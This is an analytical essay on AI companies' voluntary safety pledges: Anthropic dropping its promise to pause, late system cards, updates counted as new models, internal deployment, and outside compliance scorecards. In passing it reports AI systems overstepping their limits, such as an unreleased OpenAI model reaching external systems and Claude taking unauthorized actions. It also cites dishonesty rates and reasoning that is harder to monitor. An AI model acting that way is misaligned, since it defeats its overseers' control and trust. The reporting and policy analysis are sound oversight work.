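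A different kind of clause lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. If it relies on this argument when the risk across the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The word "uniquely" in Meta's threshold allows a similar argument without a separate clause.

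The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards do little good if the same help is available elsewhere. Suppose the biology company's filter stops 90% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a model that is just as good at biology but has a filter that stops only half. Attackers will use the rival's model, so the company's better filter will prevent few attacks and still lose it some legitimate customers.

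But the rival may improve its filter next month. If the biology company has weakened its own in the meantime, attackers will choose its model. The rival could then cite the biology company's weak filter as a reason to loosen its own again. A competitor clause should therefore allow only temporary weakening, for example by requiring the company to restore its safeguards within 30 days of the rival's improvement. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival limits this cycle, but only if OpenAI can accurately judge safeguards it can't inspect.

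### The argument over dropping the pause

Anthropic dropped the pause mainly because of competition. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but said it was likely enough to prepare for.

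The events of 2026 support this argument less than one might expect. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two safety incidents. Both companies stayed in the leading group.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced further delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a release, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic seems to have taken several measures at once. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse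 filters improved, and had separately limited staff use of one model. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

These cases show that a leading company can withstand a pause of a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence about a year-long pause, which the old policy could in principle have required. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observes of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Kaplan's argument may still be correct for a long pause, but that would justify limiting the guaranteed pause to, for example, three months rather than removing the promise altogether.

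Holden Karnofsky's reason for the change was that Anthropic's old policy created pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent, since finding them could force a very costly slowdown. If he is right, removing that penalty should have made Anthropic more willing to admit that it had reached a threshold.

There is some evidence for Karnofsky's view. In February, under the old policy, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its research threshold. In November, under the new policy, the company announced that it had met the threshold. But in those nine months its models also improved a great deal, and it revised the threshold's definition. The biological threshold is evidence against Karnofsky's view, since Anthropic replaced it in May with one that its models do not meet.

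Another way to remove the pressure he describes is to have someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Employees would then have less opportunity to talk themselves into a convenient answer, and the consequence could stay in place.

Karnofsky also argues, in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that company policies can be useful without "being ironclad". He hoped that governments with the will to act would treat voluntary practices as a minimum for regulation. GovAI confirms that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This makes it more serious for a company to drop its promise to pause, because if lawmakers build on what companies already promise, the law becomes less likely to require a pause.

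#### The criticism that the promise was never a commitment

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes this prediction as correct. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for abandoning a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a follow-up, he adds that people had relied on the broken promises when making important decisions. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

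The timing supports the critics, since Anthropic dropped the promise two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to show that a model had not crossed one of its thresholds. Crossing that threshold would not have forced an immediate pause, because the policy first required a written case that the company had dealt with the main misalignment risks, but the promise was closer than ever to requiring a real sacrifice.

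Anthropic's promise was still a limited commitment, because breaking it had consequences. The company had to announce the change and defend it in public, and it lost some trust among people whose opinion it values. The prospect of these consequences probably discouraged smaller retreats before February 2026. It was enough to influence ordinary decisions, but not enough to outweigh the prospect of stopping while competitors continued.

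### Does revising a framework breach the Seoul Commitments?

Revising a framework does not in itself breach the Seoul text, as long as the company publishes the change and the reasons for it. Anthropic published both when it released version 3.0 of its framework.

It is less clear whether a company can use a revision to remove the promise to stop. In AGORA's copy, the preamble lets companies change their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise to stop in paragraph IV. It seems fairer to read this as letting companies change how they measure and reduce risk, while still requiring them to stop if they cannot reduce it enough. Read literally, the preamble lets a company drop any of the eight promises by publishing an explanation. The signatories would then have committed to little more than announcing changes, and it is hard to believe that Bengio was welcoming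 that.

On this reading, Anthropic's current policy does not meet paragraph IV. The Seoul text makes further development depend on whether the remaining risk is below the threshold. Anthropic instead asks whether the benefits justify the risk, and it may take competitors into account. The company could reply that the Seoul text allows thresholds based on "other relevant risk factors", which might include what competitors have already released. But the thresholds in its policy describe an AI system's capabilities and do not mention competitors.

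A weak process does not by itself show that Anthropic broke its central promise to stop. A critic would need to show that the company developed or released a model that it had itself judged too risky even with its safeguards. The November announcement does not establish this, because it concerns capability, not the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's next risk report is a better place to look, because the company has promised to acknowledge there any model that poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

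The Seoul text also sets no notice period for revisions. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it could loosen a threshold and release a model under the new rule on the same day. The biology company's rule guards against this by applying changes only to untested models. Six months' notice of any loosening would also give outsiders time to object.

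## How to publish a risk assessment before release

In the voluntary pledges, companies promised to test models before release and to be open about the results, but none of the pledges requires them to publish a risk assessment by then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now usually publish a system card on launch day. In most of the disputed cases since 2025, the company argued that the launch was only an experiment, that the model wasn't new, or that it wasn't at the frontier.

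### What the companies promised to publish

| Text | What the company should publish | Deadline | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitment 6 (2023) | A report on each significant public release more powerful than the current frontier | None | Findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose |
| G7 code of conduct, reporting clause (2023) | Capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | None | Not specified |
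| Seoul paragraph VII (2024) | How it carries out paragraphs I to VI | None | Information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets |
| Seoul paragraph VIII (2024) | How, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risk | None | Nothing |

The White House document comes closest to setting a deadline for publication. Its introduction gives companies a duty to establish that a product is safe before launch, which includes testing it and "making the results of those assessments public". This could be read as requiring companies to publish the results before launch. However, the introduction only sets out principles. A critic can use it to show what people expected in 2023, but it is weak evidence of a breach.

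The exceptions in paragraph VII are ambiguous. In AGORA's copy, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If the quoted phrase applies only to commercial secrets, the company may withhold information that increases risk even slightly. If it applies to both, the company has to weigh the added risk against the public benefit. The second reading makes more sense, because almost any fact about a dangerous model could help an attacker a little.

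The exceptions do not apply to paragraph VIII. The biology company could keep the details of a government institute's tests secret, but it could not cite commercial secrecy to avoid saying whether governments were involved.

Companies have also made their own commitments, and Google's is the most explicit about timing. In April 2025, its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that Google releases experimental versions in a limited way to collect feedback and publishes a model card at the production launch, according to TIME. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations and its model cards contain a summary. OpenAI publishes a collection of system cards for "deployed AI systems". Anthropic publishes system cards for its releases and separate risk reports, which can cover models it has not released.

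Unlike the pledges, California's law sets a deadline, so if a developer publishes a card on time in 2026, the law may be as much the reason as the pledges.

### What a useful assessment contains

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes a good test. An outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. If one of these steps is missing, the reader has to trust the company's conclusion.

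In practice, the biology company's report would need seven parts.

| Part | What the company would report | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The exact version and every mode on offer | Whether the results apply to the model they are using |
| Methods | Tools, time, number of attempts, safeguards on or off | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test |
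| Results | All scores, including unwelcome ones, beside the threshold | How close the model came |
| Safeguards | What each one does and how testers attacked it | Whether the protection would survive a determined attacker |
| Outside findings | Who tested, when, with what access, and where they disagreed | Whether anyone independent has checked |
| Remaining risk | An estimate with the safeguards in place, and how uncertain it is | How much danger the company is accepting |
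| Reason for release | Who decided, and why the remaining risk is acceptable | Whether the company followed its framework |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers most of these parts in its opening summary. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it does not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards from the previous version. It also raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents. The weak point is that the summary's passage on biology ends with the safeguards and doesn't say how much biological risk remains once they are in place.

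Unwelcome results belong near the front of a risk assessment. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in the opening summary of GPT-6 Astra's card that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A description of test methods matters most to readers who want to compare companies. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare the models in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that the companies often test different things. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. A company can't make its rivals use its tests, but it can at least describe its own settings fully enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

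The biology company's summary might read as follows, with invented figures:

> We tested the version now on sale, in every mode, with its safeguards off. Science graduates who used it completed 1.4 times as many laboratory tasks as graduates without AI. We expect better tools to raise this to about 1.54, so we treat the model as over our limit of 1.5. With the safeguards on, specialists got dangerous help in 2 of 50 attempts, each lasting up to 40 hours. An outside laboratory checked both results and disputes our scoring of three tasks; we attach its comments. We are releasing the model because we estimate that the safeguards keep the added risk below our limit. This depends heavily on our estimate of how many people would try to get dangerous help.

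A reader can challenge every step of this. For example, a reader could point out that 2 successes in 50 attempts is a rate of 4%, but that with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Readers couldn't have calculated this if the company had written only that its safeguards were "highly effective".

#### What a company may fairly withhold

The biology company has good reasons to withhold the wording of attacks that still work, the names of the pathogens in its tests, and any laboratory procedure that would help an attacker. It should also keep some test questions secret, since future models could learn the answers in training. The model's size and training details are ordinary commercial secrets.

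A company should publish a bad score even though it may lose customers, because the score isn't a commercial secret. It should also publish the threshold, the dates of outside tests and the fact that a test failed, because none of these is much use to someone making a weapon. Where it leaves something out, it can say so, for example by stating that it has removed two pages on how testers got past the biology filter and has given those pages to the government. Readers then know that the information exists and that somebody outside the company has it.

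### The record from 2025 to 2026

In the table, the lag is the number of days between the first public access to a model and the company's first system card for it. Zero means the same day. The dates for the late cases come mainly from TIME and from *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The dates for the on-time cases come from the companies' own documents and from launch reports such as *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Constellation Research, 2026) and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

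| Model | First public access | First system card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | By 9 April 2025 | 4 at most |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | No report |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Disputed; see below | 42 or more |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
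| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | 7, if the Gemini 3.1 Pro card counts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
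| Gemini 4 Argon | By October 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 8 at most |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |
| 857 releases by nine Chinese developers | 2021 to September 2026 | 9 by launch, 22 later | No matching results for the rest |

Grok 4 has the longest lag among the American models that received a card. TIME reported on 29 August 2025, 51 days after the launch, that xAI had not yet released a safety report. The card is dated 20 August, which would make the lag 42 days.

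The clear delays fall between February and August 2025, and OpenAI and Google published on time after that. California's law can't fully explain the change, because both companies published same-day cards in 2025, before it took effect, though they may have been preparing for it. Public criticism of the delays may also have helped. The table can't be used to calculate how often companies are late, because it includes the best-known failures and is not a random sample. It also leaves out newer models from Meta and xAI, for which at least one of the two dates is uncertain.

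Google's records make its publication lags hard to check. Google DeepMind's official list, *Model cards*, has a single column for the date a card was "published or updated". The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives 27 June 2025, although the first card appeared on 16 April. The date for Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October 2026, could therefore be the date of original publication or of a later edit. A change log, such as the one in OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, solves this problem.

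The lag also doesn't measure how informative a card is. Meta published its card for Llama 4 within four days, but critics said it was too short and lacked detail. Meta has since produced a separate safety and preparedness report for its Muse Spark model.

#### Chinese releases

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters story about a study by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

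These figures show that publication is rare in China, but the 96% is not a rate of broken pledges. Only two of the nine companies, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax, have signed the Seoul Commitments. The count also begins two years before the White House commitments and covers all releases, many of which were probably well below the frontier. Checking whether the two signatories kept their pledges would require counting only the frontier models they have released since signing.

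### Publishing before access opens

A card published on release day satisfies every pledge, but outsiders have no time to read it before the model is in use. Mowshowitz (2026) published *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a section-by-section reading of OpenAI's card, on 21 November, four days after the launch. That is quick for a document of this length, and he skipped the parts that looked as expected. If he had found a serious mistake, OpenAI could have restricted the model because it runs on OpenAI's computers, but a company that had released the weights could not have taken them back.

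The case against publishing earlier is mainly commercial. If a card appears a week before release, competitors learn what is coming and how good it is. The company may also still be fixing the model that week, in which case the card would describe a version that is never released.

A staged release avoids some of this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying users over the following days. Most customers therefore received it after the card was public. The gap was only a few days, and OpenAI did not present it as a comment period, but another company could lengthen it and use it as one.

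The biology company might plan its release like this:

- **Four weeks before general release:** Freeze the model, so that the report describes the version customers will get.
- **Three weeks before:** Send outside testers the passages about their work, and give the government the full report.
- **Two weeks before:** Publish the report, with a list of what it omits, and open access to a small group of vetted laboratories.
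- **Release day:** Confirm that the model is unchanged, or publish new results for whatever has changed.

If the company retrains the model after the freeze, it should repeat the affected tests and move the release date. It should also say in advance what kind of outside finding would make it delay the release, since otherwise the two weeks may achieve little.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of late publication. According to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google let anyone use the model for free from 25 March 2025 under the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental", without publishing any information about safety tests. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that the model had gone through testing before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google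 published a short model card on 16 April and expanded it to 17 pages on 28 April. In the longer version, Google reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

Whether Google was late depends on what counts as the release.

| Definition of release | Date | Short card, 16 April | Fuller card, 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental access | 25 March 2025 | 22 days late | 34 days late |
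| General availability | 17 June 2025 | 62 days early | 50 days early |

General availability is when Google considered the model finished and supported it for business customers. If that counts as release, Google published its risk assessment nearly two months early, even though the public had been using the model since March.

For a promise about risk, release is better defined as first access, because a person who wants help with a pathogen can seek it from a model even if the company calls that model experimental. TIME also notes that Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before Doshi described such releases as limited. The card covered this same model, as Google DeepMind explains in a footnote to an updated version, which says that the model it first called "Preview" is now called "Experimental (03-25)".

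Google's best defence is that companies need feedback from real users before they finish a model, and that a full report on every trial version would delay that feedback. This would be a good argument for a small trial with a few thousand testers. It is much weaker here because Google said it had already run the tests, so it only had to write up the results.

#### The protest by British lawmakers

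In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul Commitments. The letter now has 63 signatories. The parliamentarians called the company's release of a model "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They demanded that Google define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

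A Google spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul, and that UK AISI and other outside testers had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In April, the company had told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

Google is right that it did not miss a deadline, because the Seoul text sets none. The lawmakers also exaggerate slightly when they write that the first card appeared a month after the release, since it appeared after 22 days.

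Their complaint about outside testers is stronger. In April Google did not answer journalists who asked whether government institutes had tested the model. The 28 April card mentions "third-party external testers" but doesn't name them, and PauseAI found no names in the technical reports Google published up to June. A spokesperson told TIME only in August, about five months after the launch, that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and UK AISI. Google could argue that a general description of its process satisfies paragraph VIII, but that is hard to reconcile with its failure to say whether any government had taken part.

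TIME also learned that UK AISI received the model only after its public release. Paragraph I calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so this was not in itself a breach. But the timing makes Google's reply misleading. When responding to a complaint about what it had done before release, the company cited UK AISI's checks as part of its "development process", even though they came too late to influence the release.

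### When an update counts as a new model

A company that publishes a report for every new model can still avoid one by deciding that a model isn't new. This decision matters because an updated version can be much more capable than an earlier model. Gallagher reports that Google's 12 February 2026 update of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more computation on a hard problem, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

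Under its safety framework, Google evaluates an updated model if the update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch.

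On 19 February, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean that users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the "technical foundation" of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that the two are closely related, but not proof that they are identical.

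Deep Think uses more computation than Gemini 3 Pro does in its ordinary mode, so part of the score's increase from 31.1% to 84.6% could come from the mode rather than from a new model. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer.

But Google's framework calls for additional evaluations after a material increase in performance, whether or not the underlying model is new, and by any ordinary standard this increase was material. If Google ran those evaluations, it may have followed its framework. However, outsiders had no report on them. They had only a statement that the new tests had gone well and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* from November, which covers the older model.

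Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers an earlier version of Deep Think separately from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company's list of model cards has no separate entry for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

The White House clause covers significant "model public releases", so a company could argue that it excludes a new mode such as Deep Think. The Seoul Commitments, however, cover "models or systems". A model combined with a method for using more computation is reasonably called a system, so calling Deep Think a mode does not exempt it from the Seoul Commitments.

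OpenAI relied on a different definition for GPT-4.1. Nolan reports that it published no safety report because the model was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The wording of both pledges supports OpenAI, as neither covers a model clearly weaker than the best available. But a cheaper model can reach more people than the best one, and its safeguards may be worse, which outsiders couldn't check for GPT-4.1.

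A short update is often enough. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, states that the approach to safeguards is largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This spares readers from going through the same material again. The biology company could adopt a rule that avoids arguments about names: it publishes a full report if any version or mode scores at least 10% higher than the last reported one on its dangerous-capability tests, and a short update for every other release. (The 10% is invented, and the company would need a lower figure for a model already close to its threshold.)

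### Models that only staff use

All the lags in the table start at public access, but a model can be dangerous before then. In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal test. A model that helps to build its successor can also sabotage research or weaken safeguards inside the company before release.

White House commitment 6 does not cover models that a company uses internally but has not released. The Seoul text does, because its paragraph I applies to the whole life cycle. However, a company could satisfy the Seoul wording by describing its procedures in general terms, without mentioning any particular model its staff are using.

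Companies report on internal use, but usually after it has begun. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 each have a section on internal deployment. Going by the Astra card's table of contents, that section takes up less than a page in a document whose assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, but the public learned the details at release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published two months earlier, had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. The requirement for Astra partly meets this recommendation, but it doesn't make publication any earlier.

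Cancelled models are a bigger gap in reporting. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become worse on safety, and the White House clause required no report because the company never released the model. If companies publish reports only on models that pass, outsiders will see a better safety record than the true one. A short account of what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra would probably help other developers more than another on-time model card for a model without serious problems.

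Anthropic has a better approach. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes an August risk report that covers a model Anthropic had not released. The report covers the company's risks as a whole, so it doesn't have to wait for a launch. A company can also discuss an internal model without revealing its commercial name, as Anthropic did with the label "Model 2".

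Companies may object that such reports alert competitors and thieves to a valuable model. This concern justifies leaving out technical details, or delaying publication by a few weeks while the government receives the full version, but not withholding the report for as long as the model stays inside the company. If the biology company's staff started using its model on 1 March and the company published a card only at release on 1 September, the model would have been in internal use for 184 days without a public report. Reports every three months on all models in internal use would cut that wait by about half, and would also cover models that the company never sells.

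## How to check from outside whether a pledge was kept

An outsider checking whether the biology company kept a pledge needs to find out whether the company published the document it promised, whether the document contains what the pledge calls for, and whether the company then followed it. Checking publication takes minutes, but checking conduct usually requires records that only the company has.

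| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Who can check | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish it? | A dated copy on the company's website or in a web archive | Anyone | Taking a later version as proof that the company met the deadline |
| Does it contain what the company promised? | The pledge and the document, compared line by line | Anyone with time, though readers will disagree about vague passages | Giving credit for a heading with nothing specific under it |
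| Did the company follow it? | Test results, logs, minutes of decisions, accounts from staff and auditors | Mostly people with inside access | Treating the absence of reported breaches as compliance |

Suppose the biology company promised to have an outside laboratory test every model. Anyone can check on its website whether the framework exists and includes that rule. To check whether the test happened, an outsider needs the system card and preferably confirmation from the laboratory. If neither the company nor the laboratory reports a test, outsiders can't tell whether one took place. Companies sometimes publish enough to reveal their own breach. xAI, for example, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% against a limit of 50%. But few frameworks include a numerical limit that published results can be compared with.

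### Five studies of several companies

Most of the evidence comes from five comparisons. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies that signed the 2023 pledge. METR counted the frameworks published under the Seoul Commitments, and The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original signatories. A fourth study compared twelve safety frameworks with risk management in older industries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades companies' safety practices about twice a year, most recently in July 2026.

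| Study | Companies and date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 White House signatories, evidence to 31 December 2024 | 30 yes-or-no items | Average 53%; OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| The Midas Project | 16 original Seoul signatories, February 2025 | Letter grades | Ten missed at least one part; best grade B- (Anthropic); six Fs |
| METR | 20 Seoul signatories, March 2025 | Count of published frameworks | 12 had one; 6 had nothing; 2 had partial substitutes |
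| Study of twelve frameworks | 12 companies with frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere); median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, evidence to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators, seven reviewers | C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral) |

The scores are not comparable because each study used a different standard. Anthropic came top in three of the studies, with a B-, 34% and a C+.

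#### Publication

The often-repeated figure that eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had no framework comes from METR's list and is reliable only for March 2025. The eight include IBM and Samsung, which had published something related. METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks again covered twelve companies, so few of the eight seem to have published a framework that year.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no published framework. It also urged Mistral to publish a "full" one, which leaves open whether Mistral had a partial one. A current list of companies without a published framework can therefore include Z.ai with confidence and Mistral with some caution. Adding 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, the other four companies for which METR found nothing, would require checking their websites first.

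#### Content

A published framework can still fall short of the pledge. The Midas Project found that Meta and xAI, among others, had not fulfilled every part of the Seoul Commitments, although METR lists a framework for both (xAI's was a draft). METR lists frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories, but the Midas Project found that only six had fully met the commitments. If all ten had published by the time of the grading, at least four of their frameworks were incomplete. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including the six that passed.

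The study of twelve frameworks set a much higher standard. Its criteria come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and assigns responsibility for risks. The median score of 18% measures how well the frameworks met those criteria, not how many of its Seoul promises the typical company kept, since no company promised to match the risk management of those industries. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

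The study found that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted every leading practice that at least one of the twelve companies already followed. It also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would decide or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

#### Conduct

Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring what companies did. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 items, each quoted from the original wording. For example, the items for the commitment to protect model weights are cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. They then used an AI search tool to help search each company's blog posts, model cards, technical papers and policies, and made 480 yes-or-no decisions.

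The scores excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to judge it. This was fair to the companies, but it means the scores show what companies have documented, which may differ from what they have done. A company that exaggerates in a blog post can earn the same point as one that describes its practice accurately.

The ranking also needs to allow for differences in when companies signed and which models their promises covered. Apple, which ranked last, signed in July 2024 and had five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while the first seven companies had 17. The first signatories' promises applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier, but those of the eight that joined in September 2023 applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Some companies promised to guard model weights although,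 as Wang and colleagues point out, they largely do not develop models, so a zero for one of them is weak evidence of bad faith.

The Future of Life Institute's index also covers conduct, but most of it has little to do with any pledge. Compliance with the Seoul Commitments is one of its 37 indicators. It is grouped with nine others on information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Anthropic's B+ and Mistral's D- are grades for the whole group, so they don't show how well either company kept the Seoul pledge. DeepSeek, which never signed the pledge, also received a D-.

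Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published their average grade but kept individual grades confidential. A C+ could therefore mean that the seven experts agreed or that they disagreed widely. The index is more useful for following one company over time, because the institute keeps most indicators the same between editions. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI fell from D to F. The survey also collects information that a search of websites would miss, though only five of the nine companies completed it.

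### How silence changes a score

All these studies needed a rule for cases where a company disclosed nothing. Suppose a researcher checks ten promises by the biology company and finds that it kept five and broke two, but finds no information about the other three.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count silence as failure | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Leave silence out | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Assume that the company met every undisclosed item | 8 of 10 | 80% |

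The company kept between 50% and 80% of its promises. The 71% figure would be a good estimate only if the three undisclosed promises were like the seven disclosed ones. They probably aren't, because companies have more reason to hide a failure than a success.

The scoring rule also affects what companies choose to disclose. If the biology company stopped disclosing its two failures, its score would rise from 71% to 100% under the rule that excludes undisclosed items. Counting undisclosed items as failures removes that incentive, because the score stays at 50% either way, but it also gives companies no credit for admitting a failure. The simplest solution is to publish all three counts (five met, two failed, three undisclosed) so readers can see how much of the score depends on the missing items.

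Wang and colleagues gave a score of zero where a company had disclosed nothing. They argue that this is appropriate for prominent public promises by companies that say they support transparency, but they acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish information. A missing report breaks that commitment if the model is within its scope, but a company may have kept the other seven without telling anyone.

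This matters most for the study's worst result, an average of 17% for the security of model weights. With three items for each of the 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned about eight between them, and the other eleven companies scored zero. Companies lost some of the remaining points, roughly 40, because they failed to meet an item and others because they disclosed nothing about it, in unknown proportions. The scores therefore don't show whether the eleven companies protect their weights.

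In December 2024, DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that promised to assess the safety of their models before making them public. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, relay a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but has not disclosed the results. An assessor who counts silence as failure would record that no tests took place. If the report is right, DeepSeek may have kept its promise, but outsiders can't tell which models it tested or whether it did so before release.

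The total score also depends on how the items are weighted. OpenAI's 83.3% equals 25 of the 30 items, so all items seem to count equally. Seven items cover public reporting and three cover the security of model weights, so a company would score 23% for doing everything on reporting alone and 10% for doing everything on security alone. For a reader worried mainly about theft, the three security items are more useful than the total.

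A journalist or official can check a single company the same way, by copying each promise word for word, saving a dated copy of the evidence for it, and marking it as met, failed or undisclosed. They should send the list to the company before publishing it, because the reply may settle some of the undisclosed items, and a refusal to reply is worth reporting.

### Whether the pledges changed behaviour

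Three companies had a safety framework before they signed the Seoul Commitments. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, four days before the pledge. By March 2025, METR listed frameworks from ten of the 16 original signatories and from two that joined later, Magic and Nvidia.

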